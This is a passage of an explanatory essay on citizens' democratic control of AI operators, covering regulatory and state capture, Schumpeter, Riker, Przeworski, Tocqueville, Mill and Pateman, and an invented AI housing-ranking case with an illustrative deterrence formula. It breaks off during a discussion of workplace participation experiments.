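# AI automation, citizens' capacity for democratic control and resistance to capture

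## What democratic control of AI operators requires, and what capture is

Democratic control is citizens' ability to notice what power-holders do, judge it, organise a response and impose a penalty or a change. Most writing on the subject is about governments. Artificial intelligence (AI) widens the question to include AI operators, the companies and public agencies that build, own or deploy AI systems. Operators decide how these systems behave, and so how the systems treat the people who deal with them.

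Only a few private companies operate AI at the largest scale. Advanced AI runs on many specialised chips, and the research group Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Owning chips is not the same as deciding what a chatbot will say, but a small number of companies also control cloud services, data, the underlying models and the channels through which AI reaches users, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026).

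Public agencies are AI operators too. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) lists 3,611 AI uses across 56 US federal agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) notes that some of these uses are still only planned.

An operator's design choices should be treated as a matter of public power, rather than engineering, because they can set public policy. *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from the Knight Institute at Columbia University, defines an AI system in civic use as "a sociotechnical embodiment of public policy". One of its examples is a tool that predicts who will succeed as a teacher. Somebody has to decide how many good candidates the tool may wrongly turn away in order to keep out bad ones. That is a decision about who is harmed by the tool's errors, even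 when a programmer makes it by setting a number.

The point is easiest to accept when a government runs the system itself. It is less clear when the government contracts the work out, and *Fighting Power with Power* (Bagg 2021) treats state services in private hands as a grey area between public and private power. A company that sells photo-editing software exercises almost no public power, but one that does a state's work under contract exercises at least some. A company whose system people cannot realistically refuse or leave comes close to exercising public power too.

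### Four steps of control

An invented case illustrates the parts of democratic control. A city has 8,000 households waiting for public housing. It hires a contractor whose AI system scores and ranks every household. City officials approve the ranking each month. The city council appoints the members of a housing board, which supervises the contractor.

Someone has to **notice** what is happening, which is hard because each household sees only its own place on the list. If households with a disabled member wait four months longer than others, no single family can tell. The pattern shows up only in records that cover everyone, which the city or the contractor holds.

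The US federal inventory of AI uses shows how patchy such records can be even when the law requires them. GovExec reports 56 agencies and a 105% rise in uses over 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* reports 41 agencies and a 69% rise. Their totals for 2025 are nearly the same, so their totals for 2024 must differ. Brookings also notes that agencies write their own entries, that some offices are unsure what to report, and that some uses have no identifier that would let outsiders track them from year to year.

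**Judge.** A longer wait for disabled applicants does not by itself show that they were wronged. The system may mark them down, or the city may own few flats with step-free access, in which case a human clerk would have produced the same queue. To judge, people need a standard for what housing priority should depend on and someone who has to answer their questions.

**Organise.** If forty families each write an angry letter, the city can file them as separate complaints. If the families find one another, compare dates, agree on a demand and send people to the next board meeting, the city faces collective pressure. But organising takes time, and a family that stays at home gains as much from success as one that turns up.

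**Sanction.** Finally, the families, or someone acting for them, must be able to penalize the operator or make it change course. Voters can remove the mayor, a court can strike down the ranking, the council can cancel the contract, and a newspaper can damage the contractor's reputation in the next city where it bids.

Three of these steps have close matches in the scholarly literature on accountability. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For Bovens, publishing information does not amount to accountability, since it may not lead to scrutiny by anyone in particular. The possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from merely supplying facts.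 The sanction need not be imposed, and it need not come from the body that passed judgement. For example, an ombudsman with no power to punish can still hand a finding to a parliament that has that power.

This scheme leaves out organising because Bovens's forums (parliaments, courts, audit offices, ministers and journalists) exist before the trouble starts. The families on the housing list have to become a forum themselves or persuade an existing one to take up their case. Each step can fail while the others hold, so it is useful to consider them separately. A city could publish every score and give tenants a vote on the contract, and still escape control because nobody had the free time to work through the scores.

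### What capture is

Control can also fail through capture, which is the steady use of public power, or of a body meant to oversee others, to benefit a narrow group at the public's expense. A single favour is not enough. The definition includes oversight bodies because a group can often get its way without any change in the law by disabling whoever would have stopped it. A rule that gives wheelchair users priority for ground-floor flats is not capture because, although it benefits a narrow group, it does not do so at the public's expense.

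The modern theory of capture starts with the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Because the state can coerce and firms cannot, industries ask it for subsidies, barriers against new rivals, measures that hold back substitute products and help in fixing prices. They often succeed because an industry gains a great deal from a favourable rule and will provide votes and money to the party that supplies it. The cost is spread over millions of voters, each of whom loses too little to make learning about the rule worthwhile.

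Stigler tested this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where more farmers owned trucks and where trucks threatened railways less because rail freight travelled longer distances. They were also looser where roads were better, which a legislator acting in the public interest would also want.

Stigler's theory only partly fits the housing list. As he would predict, city taxpayers each lose a little from a bad contract and have little reason to study it. But the households at the bottom of the list may lose a home. They have every reason to care, but they lack votes and money.

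Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, observe, but the name stuck to the idea. The most careful definition comes from Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Regulation is captured when it is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They ask three things of anyone who alleges it:

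- an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong
- evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
- evidence that the industry meant to bring the move about, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it

This standard is much stricter than that of Stigler, who was willing to infer a rule's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss object that every policy benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for beneficiaries will find some.

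State capture is a wider concept, which researchers at the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development developed to describe the former Soviet bloc in the 1990s, where well-connected firms were buying the basic rules of new market economies. Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, in *Seize the state, seize the day* (2000), used a survey of firms to separate three practices that people tend to lump together as corruption. In state capture, firms shape the rules through private payments to officials. In influence, they shape the rules without paying. In administrative corruption, they pay to bend how officials apply existing rules. *State Capture in Transition*, Hellman and Kaufmann's later submission to South Africa's official inquiry into state capture, reports that in countries with much capture, the firms that practised it grew more than twice as fast as other firms. Business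 as a whole in those countries grew less than half as fast as in countries with little capture.

Later writers have broadened the concept. *State capture and development* (Dávid-Barrett, 2023) extends it from lawmaking to policy implementation and to the courts, auditors, media and civic groups that hold power to account. Politicians, rather than businesses, can also lead the capture, as Dávid-Barrett describes in Hungary under Viktor Orbán.

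Lobbying and other ordinary influence are not capture as long as the regulator can still say no and sometimes does, even if an operator argues its case forcefully and with expensive help. Payment is a convenient but unreliable way to distinguish influence from capture. Hellman and Kaufmann themselves later stressed that capture can be legal, particularly where the people who benefit also write the law on lobbying and campaign money.

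### Three versions of the housing case

Suppose first that the contractor also manages some of the city's housing blocks for a fee. Over six years it gives board members paid speaking work and hints at jobs. Its internal emails show that it aims to change the scoring so that the cheapest tenants to house end up in its own blocks. The board approves the change and then turns down two requests for an audit. City law requires that homes go to those in greatest need, and those households now wait longer. This case passes all three of Carpenter and Moss's tests for capture. It is regulatory capture because the contractor has steered its own supervisor. If it had paid council members to rewrite the housing law, or helped a mayor pack the board and the audit office with allies, state capture would be the better name.

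In another version, the contractor makes a healthy profit while its system pushes homeless families down the list for a year. The cause is blank address fields in the city's own records, and nobody at the company wanted this result. A charity complains, and the board orders a repair. The harm was serious and the company did well throughout, but this was a mistake that oversight caught rather than a case of capture.

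In the doubtful case, the contractor argues at a public hearing that yearly outside audits cost too much, and the council drops them. Eighteen months later, the city's housing director takes a senior post with the contractor.

Saunders and Malone (2025), in *State Capture*, a briefing for the intergovernmental body International IDEA, list such job moves among the warning signs. They concede that capture can be hard to tell from hard-nosed but normal politics, since everyone involved will offer a respectable reason. They also note that some observers partly blamed the practice in South Korean shipping for the regulatory failures behind the 2014 Sewol ferry accident. Carpenter and Moss would call the charge plausible but unproven. They cite an 1892 letter in which a corporate lawyer advised a railway president to keep the new federal railway commission because it would come to share the railways'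 view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it shows only what one interested man predicted.

Bagg's looser definition counts public power that serves a faction at the public's expense as capture, whether or not anyone intended it, so the housing case might qualify if the missing audits did enough damage. In *Resisting 'State Capture' as a Democratic Priority*, a review of Bagg's later book, Gandhi warns that politicians can use a loose definition to attack their opponents. Carpenter and Moss admit that requiring proof of intent will miss some real cases. That stricter test seems right for an accusation but too strict for opening an inquiry. In the housing case, the director's new job is a good reason to ask for the emails, even without proof of intent.

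The degree of capture also matters. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong when the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or replacing it entirely. A housing board that is lenient about late reports needs reform, while one that exists to shield the contractor may need to be abolished.

### Using AI, understanding it and having power over it

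Familiarity is regular first-hand use of AI systems, whether or not the user understands them. AI knowledge is an understanding of how the systems work, where they fail and who decides what they do. Power over operators is the ability to make them change. Discussion of "AI literacy" can easily confuse the three, but the housing list shows that a person can have one without the others. One applicant uses a chatbot every day but doesn't know that a scoring system exists. Another is a statistician who could explain the system's flaws in detail but has no more power over its operator than any other applicant. The council member who can end the contract may neither use AI regularly nor understand it.

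More explanation does not by itself give people control. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that after a model's most important variables are disclosed, somebody still has to choose whether to adopt the system, how far to use it and which decisions to leave to people. It proposes judging public participation by whether the risks that participants raise lead to a redesign, a suspension or an end to the system. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* locates the worst cases where people cannot understand a decision, negotiate terms, change providers or obtain a review. Only the first of these is a lack of knowledge, and a housing applicant who fully understands the model still has no other city list to join.

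People may fail to control an operator because they lack ability or because they lack leverage, and the two are easily confused. People lack ability when they cannot follow the contract, weigh the evidence or run a meeting. Leverage is the power that comes from being needed, as a worker, taxpayer, soldier or official who could withdraw cooperation. Before the city bought its system, a dozen clerks ranked the applications by hand, and if they had refused to apply an unlawful rule, the work would have stopped. Once the system does the ranking, the clerks lose that leverage, even if they and the city's tenants are as capable as before. By contrast, an official whose signature the law still requires keeps some leverage but may no longer know how to tell a sound ranking from a bad one. Training might help that official, but it would not restore the clerks' leverage.

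### Two answers

Some people expect everyday AI use to strengthen democratic control because users see the systems fail, learn what to ask and stop being in awe of them. They think a public that uses AI daily is harder to fool about it, and draws on that experience when making complaints, attending meetings and voting.

The rival answer is that using AI makes people dependent on it. People who leave their reading, writing and judgment to AI may lose those abilities or never gain them, and operators who don't need people's work have less reason to listen to them.

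## Elections as the means of control

The elections-based account is the view that citizens control government mainly through competitive elections, which let them remove rulers. In the housing case, people who hold this view would expect a mayor seeking another term to avoid a housing scandal, and the mayor's rivals to look for one. They would not expect tenants to study the scoring system or sit through board meetings. If they are right, people could lose a good deal of knowledge and political skill to automation and still control their officials.

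### What voters have to do

The Austrian-born economist Joseph Schumpeter gave the account its modern form in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). In the chapter *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*, he attacked the old belief that the people hold definite opinions on public questions and elect representatives to carry them out. He argued instead that voters choose a government, which then decides the questions. The system is democratic because would-be leaders have to win power through "a competitive struggle for the people's vote". He thought electorates normally control their leaders only by refusing to re-elect them.

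Schumpeter thought people were intelligent but had poor political judgement. He thought they reason well about things they handle themselves and are responsible for. A lawyer studies a brief closely but does not test the political claims in his newspaper, because nothing in his working life depends on them. People think harder at bridge than when they talk politics, because a mistake at bridge shows at once and everyone knows who made it. More information does little good where nobody has to answer for a wrong opinion. Schumpeter also thought that groups with something to gain could manufacture public opinion much as advertisers sell cigarettes. He expected them to have more success than advertisers, because smokers eventually notice a bad cigarette, while voters can rarely try out a policy without much risk.

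William Riker, an American political scientist, reached an equally modest view of voting in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) without assuming that voters are careless. He drew on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into group decisions. Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, illustrates the problem with a war and three groups of citizens:

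- The all-or-nothing group would most like to escalate, would accept ending the war, and thinks the present half-measures worst.
- Doves want to end the war, and prefer the present policy to escalation.
- Centrists want to keep the present policy, and would rather escalate than withdraw.

If any two of these groups make up a majority, then a majority prefers escalating the war to ending it, a majority prefers ending it to carrying on, and a majority prefers carrying on to escalating. Whichever of these the government chooses, most citizens would have preferred one of the other two.

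Each of these citizens has consistent preferences, but the majority still has no settled will for anyone to carry out. Different voting rules can also produce different winners from the same preferences, and politicians can exploit that. One of Riker's examples is a 1956 bill to fund American schools. Its opponents helped pass an amendment that limited the money to desegregated schools, though they did not want that either, and the amended bill failed. Riker thought most members had probably preferred funding all schools to either funding only desegregated schools or passing no bill.

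An election result is poor evidence of what the people want, but it can still remove politicians from office. *Can Populism Be Defended?* (Dowding, 2006) describes Riker's version of democracy as no more than the electorate's ability to "throw the rascals out". Riker called it "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto", a phrase that *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2021) takes from a book by John Mueller.

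The political scientist Adam Przeworski expects even less of elections. In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), he imagines a country that picks its government by tossing a coin. The winners take the larger share of whatever there is to divide, up to a constitutional limit, and toss the coin again when their term ends. Przeworski asks why the losers would accept this when they could fight.

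To illustrate his answer with invented numbers, suppose the winning party gets 70 out of every 100 units of benefit each term and the loser gets 30. A loser who accepts the result gets 30 this term and can expect an average of 50 in each later term. If rebellion would bring 45 a term, rebelling yields more at first, but the totals are equal after four terms, and accepting yields more from then on. The winners also have a reason to hold the next toss, because cancelling it could start a war. Przeworski argues that voting is better than a coin toss because the vote count shows each side who would resist it and over what. He borrows Friedrich Engels's description of ballots as "paper stones".

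Przeworski defends elections as a way to avoid bloodshed, which does not show that they protect against capture. He says that rulers chosen by a coin toss have no electoral reason to behave well, since nothing they do changes their chances. Elections can discourage capture only if an official who serves a narrow group is more likely to lose than one who doesn't. Przeworski still holds to a minimal definition in *Who Decides What Is Democratic?* (2024), under which a regime is democratic if people are free to choose and remove governments.

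### What a loss of skill would damage

Przeworski argues that parties keep the peace when they expect to take turns in power, even if a coin toss decides who governs. This does not require an educated public, so AI would not weaken the argument by changing how well people read or judge. AI is a greater threat to his argument about "paper stones", which holds that votes indicate each side's fighting strength. He notes that votes stop measuring this strength once war becomes technical work for professionals. Machines that replace soldiers would make votes an even less accurate measure, however capable the citizens were.

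In Riker's account, voters need to know that they are unhappy with the people in office and to recognise those people's names on the ballot. They would still be able to do this even if their civic skills (the abilities used in political action, such as weighing claims and organising others) declined steeply.

Schumpeter's theory of democracy demands more of voters than it first appears to. For his method to work, they have to be "proof against the offerings of the crook and the crank", tolerate people who attack their most cherished ideals, and leave their representatives alone between elections. He objects even to bombarding representatives with letters and telegrams. He does not think elections can be relied on to produce these habits, so a society has to get them from somewhere else.

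Schumpeter's other conditions concern the people in government. He wanted able politicians, and civil servants strong enough to guide ministers and, if necessary, instruct them. His version of democracy therefore relies on officials for much of its skill, and automation can erode that skill too. If the city's housing staff rely on the contractor's ranking until they can't tell a good ranking from a bad one, one of his conditions is no longer met, even if voters are as capable as ever.

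Schumpeter also wanted to keep many technical matters out of party competition. He gave the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railway regulator discussed in the lawyer's 1892 letter, as one example of how to do this. He admitted that politicians could corrupt such bodies by choosing who sits on them, but he said less about the industries the bodies supervise.

Przeworski adds conditions under which elections survive. When he wrote, democracies with an income per head below $1,000 (in 1985 prices) had an expected life of about eight years, and none had ever fallen where income per head was above $6,055. Democracies were also more likely to fall when one party held over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature. He concludes that democracy lasts when the losers still have a fair chance of winning later. On this account, its survival depends more on institutions and wealth than on how much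 voters understand.

### The price of an official

Economists have tried to model exactly how the prospect of losing office restrains a politician. In an early model by Robert Barro, published in 1973, voters can see what officials do. *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) addresses the harder case in which they can't. Ferejohn was dissatisfied with theories in which citizens compare candidates' promises. In his model, voters judge an official by results, which depend partly on effort and partly on luck, and re-elect any official whose results meet a standard they have set.

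A simplified equation, which is not from either paper, shows how the mechanism applies to capture. Suppose the contractor in the housing case offers the mayor a benefit worth *b* to steer the scoring rules in its favor. Let *V* be the value to the mayor of another term, *q* the chance that people notice the capture and trace it to the mayor, and *r* the amount by which the mayor's chance of re-election then falls.

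A mayor who refuses has some chance *p* of re-election, which is worth *p* × *V*. A mayor who accepts gets *b* for certain but has a lower chance of re-election, and so can expect *b* + (*p* − *q* × *r*) × *V*. Refusing is the better choice whenever

*b* < *q* × *r* × *V*

With *V* at 100 and *r* at 0.3, a *q* of 0.5 deters offers up to 15. The table adds a case in which voters care less, so exposure lowers the mayor's chance of re-election by only 0.1 instead of 0.3. All the figures are illustrative.

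| Chance that people notice and trace the capture (*q*) | Offers deterred up to, if *r* = 0.3 | Offers deterred up to, if *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 24 | 8 |

Because the three quantities multiply, elections deter little when any one of them is very low. They do not deter a mayor in a final term, who has no re-election to lose. In a safe seat, *r* may be tiny. Incumbents win about four times in five, according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, citing a later book by Przeworski. That rate alone doesn't show that *r* is low, since incumbents might win by governing well. But Przeworski attributes it mostly to the advantages of holding office, and if he is right, many incumbents could survive a good deal of exposure.

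The formula leaves out prison, conscience and shame, all of which raise the price of buying an official. It also leaves out unelected officials. The housing director who moved to the contractor had no votes to lose, so elections could influence that decision only if the mayor expected to lose votes over it. Finally, the formula omits that voters may remove a corrupt mayor afterwards, even when the threat of defeat fails as a deterrent.

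Ferejohn mistakenly concluded that voters should hold an official to the same standard every term. In *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, a comment on the original article, Gieczewski and Li (2023) show that voters do better with standards that grow more lenient over time, because this draws more effort out of the official early on. One explanation is that the prospect of easier terms later makes office more worth keeping, which raises *V*. The basic mechanism survives the correction, but voters would have to stick to a schedule of standards for years, which is much more than Riker expected of them.

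### Automation and the chance of getting caught

Automating a decision can move *q* in either direction, because noticing that something is wrong and tracing it to someone are separate problems.

Automation could make manipulation of a housing list easier to notice. A scoring system can keep a dated log of each change to its weights and every household affected, whereas a clerk who moves a friend up the list may leave no record beyond the clerk's own memory. An opposition candidate or a local reporter with a good AI system could also compare 8,000 waiting times in an afternoon, if the city or the contractor released them.

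AI may make it harder for voters to trace a decision to the person responsible. If a city uses a contractor's model to produce a ranking, the contractor can blame the city's data for a bad result, while the city blames the model. The official who approved the ranking can say, perhaps truthfully, that nobody could have understood why it came out as it did. If everyone involved has a plausible excuse, voters may not remove anyone from office.

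Suppose that under the old system a favour had a 60% chance of being noticed, and investigators then had an 80% chance of tracing it to the right official. That makes *q* 0.48, which deters offers up to about 14. If automation raises the chance of noticing to 90% but cuts the chance of tracing to 30%, *q* falls to 0.27 and the limit drops to about 8, even though the records are far better. If the city then requires a named official to sign every change to the scoring, and this raises the chance of tracing to 90%, the limit becomes 24. These numbers are also invented, but they suggest that rules about signatures and access to logs could matter more than whether the city automates.

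The people who would lose from exposure have a reason to fight over those rules. *Ferejohn (1986)* (2011), a set of online notes on Ferejohn's model, points out that a politician can take more when voters can't observe the conditions the politician works under. Voters would therefore gain by paying a journalist to report on those conditions, and the politician would gain by paying the journalist to keep quiet. An operator that insists on keeping its logs confidential has much the same interest as the politician, and voters who get their news from a chatbot also depend on an operator for some of that reporting.

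### Whether voters punish the right things

A high *q* is of little use if voters don't respond to what comes out. The traditional reassurance is that voters needn't follow policy in detail, because they can vote retrospectively, judging the present government by whether life has gone well under it. But the American political scientists Achen and Bartels argue in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that much retrospective voting is blind, because voters punish governments for misfortunes that no government could have prevented.

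Achen and Bartels's best-known example is a series of shark attacks that killed four people in New Jersey in July 1916. They estimate that President Woodrow Wilson's share of the vote in the state's beach counties that November was about three percentage points lower than earlier voting there would have predicted. If voters blamed Wilson for the attacks, they can hardly have been distinguishing a president's failures from bad luck.

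Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall reanalysed the New Jersey shark attack case in 2018 and found the evidence inconclusive at best. Across all recorded fatal shark attacks in American history, they found little sign that such attacks hurt the president's party. The New Jersey effect shrank when they set up the comparison in other reasonable ways. They also ran the same test on places and years without shark attacks, and found apparent effects often enough to suggest that chance could have produced the original one. Achen and Bartels replied that the reanalysis left out the political history of the places involved.

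The shark-attack evidence now looks like a poor basis for a theory of democracy, but Achen and Bartels have other evidence. They also argue that voters punish governments for droughts and floods, and that they reward income growth in the months just before an election while forgetting the years before that. Their broader claim, that most people vote out of group loyalty, doesn't depend on the shark attacks.

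Random punishment also weakens control less than it might seem, because the mayor's starting chance of re-election drops out of the formula. A mayor who might lose the next election because of a drought is still less likely to win if people catch the mayor serving the contractor, and only that reduction deters. Random punishment does weaken control somewhat, because it makes future terms less certain and so lowers *V*. An electorate that ignored capture altogether would weaken it far more, because *r* would be zero.

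Dowding defends Riker along similar lines. Critics had said that if election results are as arbitrary as Riker thought, politicians have no reason to please anyone. Dowding answers that by "arbitrary" Riker meant only that a result may not reflect voters' true preferences, not that it is random. Elections give politicians a reason to be good as long as bad ones run a higher risk of removal. Dowding expects voters to tell good politicians from bad ones, and corrupt politicians to imitate honest ones to survive. That is a reasonable guess, but he offers no measurements for it. He also grants that voters can't be sure the challenger isn't corrupt as well. If both candidates for mayor are close to the contractor, exposing one may change very few votes.

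The philosopher Alexander Guerrero makes the link from ignorant voters to capture in *Lottocracy* (2024). His argument runs roughly as follows:

- Elections make officials answer to the public only if voters can follow what officials do and judge whether it was any good.
- Most voters can do neither, because modern policy is complicated and there is too much of it.
- Companies and other organised interests do follow it closely, and they can help officials to win and keep office.
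- Officials therefore have more to gain from serving those interests than from serving the public.

The second step is hard to dispute. With a housing algorithm, for example, few voters know that the scoring system exists, let alone which way somebody adjusted it.

The first step of the argument is the weakest, because voters don't have to do the watching themselves. A rival party, a newspaper or a losing bidder for the contract may do it for them, and some of these have strong reasons to find a scandal. Voters then need only enough judgement to tell a serious accusation from a made-up one. People could lose that skill too, but it is much less demanding than understanding the algorithm. The third step is also a little too pessimistic where powerful interests compete, since a favour to one company often harms another. It is more convincing where every large operator wants the same thing from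 the government, such as lighter rules.

Guerrero would replace elected legislatures with bodies of citizens chosen by lottery, each dealing with a single area of policy. These citizens would owe nothing to campaign donors, and a company couldn't cultivate them years in advance because it wouldn't know who would be chosen. But like Przeworski's coin-toss rulers, they wouldn't face re-election, so the electoral deterrent would disappear. Whether this is an improvement depends on how well bribery laws and public scrutiny would restrain people who serve only once, and defenders of elections can fairly ask for evidence on that.

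### Organised power beside the ballot

In *The Dispersion of Power*, Bagg (2024) accepts much of this criticism. He agrees that elections do not and cannot deliver popular rule, but he calls them indispensable because they prevent the most extreme forms of tyranny. Przeworski has come to a similar view, writing that "no other method of selecting our rulers, I believe, can do better" (quoted in La Vie des idées, *Elections Nothing More Nothing Less*).

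Rob Jubb, reviewing Bagg's book in *Avoiding Capture*, explains that elections force rival elites to compete, and that a politician who needs a group's votes has some reason to attend to its interests. This holds even when voters know very little and vote mostly out of loyalty. Wide suffrage also stops those in power from choosing who judges them. Jason Brennan, an American philosopher, has suggested licensing voters much as states license drivers. Bagg replies that incumbents would manipulate the test, and that there is little reason to trust the people who passed it with the interests of those who failed.

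The reply also applies to a proposal that only people with AI knowledge should vote on AI. Somebody would have to write the voters' exam, and the operators would have reason to influence who was chosen.

Elections give citizens only limited control over government. In *Avoiding Capture*, Jubb stresses Bagg's point that leaders can shape the loyalties by which voters judge them, so a government may respond faithfully to public opinion that it helped to create. Wealthy groups also keep trying to influence government between elections, when most voters have stopped paying attention. Bagg doubts that more public consultation would help much, since the same groups tend to dominate it. He wants countervailing power, meaning organisations of ordinary people strong enough to oppose elites directly, along with policies against monopoly and a large redistribution of wealth.

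The formula can show what an organisation adds. Suppose that before the tenants organise, *q* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.1, so the mayor would turn down only offers worth up to 2. A tenants' union then hires someone to go through the records, which raises *q* to 0.5, and tells its members before the election what it found, which raises *r* to 0.3. The limit rises from 2 to 15. The change in *q* alone would have raised it only to 5, and the change in *r* alone only to 6.

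In a review for the Independent Institute, Michael Munger, a political economist who once taught alongside Bagg, objects to the idea of a state that corrects imbalances of power. He thinks special interests would certainly capture a state that could reorganise industries and reassign wealth, because control of it would be so valuable. His objection is strong against the parts of Bagg's programme that need a powerful and well-meaning government, but much weaker against a tenants' union, which needs little from the state beyond the freedom to organise.

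Gandhi asks where the countervailing power would come from. He thinks only trade unions have combined mass membership with staying power, and Bagg himself doubts that the mass unions of the twentieth century will return. The programme is also circular, because it would probably take a very progressive government to carry out Bagg's reforms, and such a government might not be elected without them. Gandhi also asks what would stop a successful movement from capturing the state.

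In *Avoiding Capture*, Jubb criticizes Bagg for neglecting how electoral institutions are designed. Voting rules affect which parties form, and for many people a party is the group they are most willing to work for. Jubb finds it plausible that America's fragmented institutions and weak parties create some of the opportunities for capture, which stronger parties might remove. Przeworski's figures also suggest that institutional design matters, at least for a democracy's survival. He put the expected life of parliamentary democracies at 72 years and that of presidential ones at 21.

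Ingham's more basic objection to Riker's position is that if majorities often have no coherent will, it is hard to say what an elected government should respond to, and so in what sense citizens control its policy. People who decide a question themselves in an assembly or a referendum don't have this problem, because they have made the decision whether or not it expresses any general will. On this reading, Riker's paradoxes support direct participation better than they support his own thin version of democracy.

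Bagg's remedy requires citizens to have practical skills that the elections-based account seemed to make unnecessary. A tenants' union needs people who can read a contract, keep accounts, run a meeting and persuade neighbours to attend. Voting occasionally gives people almost no practice in these skills.

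## Self-management and participation as the means of control

The self-management account is the view that democratic control depends on habits and skills people gain by running shared affairs themselves. Its supporters accept that elections matter, but they think a public that only votes will gradually get worse at voting and at the other things control requires. In the housing case, they would want tenants to help run their own blocks long before any scandal, so that when the waiting times went wrong, some tenants would already know how to read a budget, chair a meeting and press an official for an answer.

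### Learning to govern in small things

The account's most quoted source is Alexis de Tocqueville, a French magistrate who visited the United States in 1831. His *Democracy In America* describes the townships of New England, which had two or three thousand people each. Voters elected a few "selectmen" every year to handle routine business, but the selectmen had to bring anything new to a town meeting. If the town needed a school, they explained why, what it would cost and where it might go, and the meeting chose the site and approved the tax. Any ten citizens could demand a meeting on their own proposal. Each township had nineteen principal offices and fined residents who refused to serve. Nearly all the posts were paid, so that poorer citizens could take them.

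Tocqueville wrote that "town-meetings are to liberty what primary schools are to science". He thought the lessons depended on the township having real power, because a town without power and independence might contain good subjects but would have no active citizens.

Tocqueville also described the jury as a free public school. He wasn't sure that civil juries did much for the people in the lawsuit, but he was certain that they did a great deal for the jurors, who had to attend to other people's business and answer for a decision. But he also said that the judge in a civil case has almost unlimited influence over the verdict, because the judge sums up the arguments, directs the jurors to the question of fact and tells them the law. Jurors may therefore learn deference as well as judgement. A housing board that approves whatever ranking the contractor supplies would teach its members little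 about judgement for the same reason.

Voluntary associations taught people to act together. When Tocqueville first heard that 100,000 Americans had publicly pledged not to drink spirits, he thought it was a joke, but he later saw the sense in it. In France, he thought, each of them would have written separately to ask the government to watch the public houses. He feared a vicious circle in which government takes over the work of associations, people lose the idea of acting together, and they then need the government even more.

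Tocqueville's evidence for all this is weaker than his prose suggests. He was writing mainly about free white men. He also says that New Englanders' political education was already complete when they arrived in America. If so, their habits may have produced the town meeting rather than the reverse.

Tocqueville's best-known warning is about people who stop governing themselves. He imagined an "immense and tutelary power" that looks after everyone's security, pleasures and main concerns, and spares them "all the care of thinking and all the trouble of living". This power would be mild and could be elected. Tocqueville thought an elected guardian much better than an unelected one, but he didn't think elections cured the problem. People would shake off their dependence just long enough to choose a master and then go back to it. They would gradually lose the ability to think and act for themselves,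 and eventually become unfit even to choose who governs them.

Tocqueville's argument directly challenges the elections-based account, although he and Schumpeter both thought that people reason well about things they handle and are responsible for. Schumpeter concluded that voters should leave government to the people they elect, while Tocqueville concluded that citizens should be responsible for more things.

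The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made a similar case in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He argued that even rule by a wise, just and perfectly informed despot would mean one extraordinarily active mind managing "a mentally passive people". Few people, in his view, think hard about questions when their thoughts can have no effect, or train for a job they will never have a chance to do. Mill considered a good despotism more harmful than a bad one in an advanced country, because it does more to weaken people's energy.

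Later in *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill says that most people's work is routine and concerns only their own needs. Serving on a jury or in a parish office teaches them to weigh other people's interests and apply rules other than their private preferences, alongside people with more practice at it. Mill thought even the smallest public function useful. But because most people in any community larger than a small town can take part in only minor public business, he concluded that government has to be representative. He wanted both elections and participation, and he warned that a thoroughly passive people would use elections to choose their tyrants.

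### Cole, Pateman and the workplace

Most adults work, but few sit on juries and many never hold local office. G. D. H. Cole, an English socialist who wrote his main books on the subject around the First World War, thought that taking orders all day trains people to obey, and that voting every few years can't undo that training. He wanted workers to govern their own industries.

The British political theorist Carole Pateman turned this into a claim that researchers could test. Pateman (1970), in *Participation and Recent Theories of Democracy*, was replying to the theorists who followed Schumpeter. Surveys had shown that most citizens took little interest in politics and that authoritarian attitudes were widespread, particularly in the working class. The theorists concluded that mass participation was unrealistic and possibly dangerous. Pateman thought they had mistaken an effect of institutions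 for a fact about people. Working-class citizens take part less because their jobs teach them that they have no say, and because taking part in politics as it stands looks pointless to them. Set out as premises, her argument runs roughly as follows:

- People who share in running their workplace become more competent at making decisions together, and more confident that they can influence them.
- They carry this competence and confidence over from work into politics.
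- Rulers find it harder to insulate themselves from a public that has more of both.

Pateman separates two forms of real participation in running a workplace from "pseudo-participation", in which managers consult workers mainly to win their consent to a decision already made. In partial participation, workers influence a decision that managers still make. In full participation, everyone has equal power to decide. She also distinguishes participation on the shop floor from participation in higher management. Workers at the British firms she examined showed little interest in higher-level decisions, but she argued that participating on the shop floor prepares people to make them.

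### Whether taking part builds competence and confidence

*Participatory practices at work change attitudes and behavior toward societal authority* (Wu and Paluck, 2020) reports two randomised experiments on this question. The larger one took place in a textile factory in China, with 1,752 workers in 65 sewing groups, and more than 90% of the workers were women. Deference can be a deep habit in such a workplace. During an earlier pilot study, according to *From the Factory Production Floor*, workers lined up for a meeting in two straight rows like soldiers, although their supervisor had never required it.

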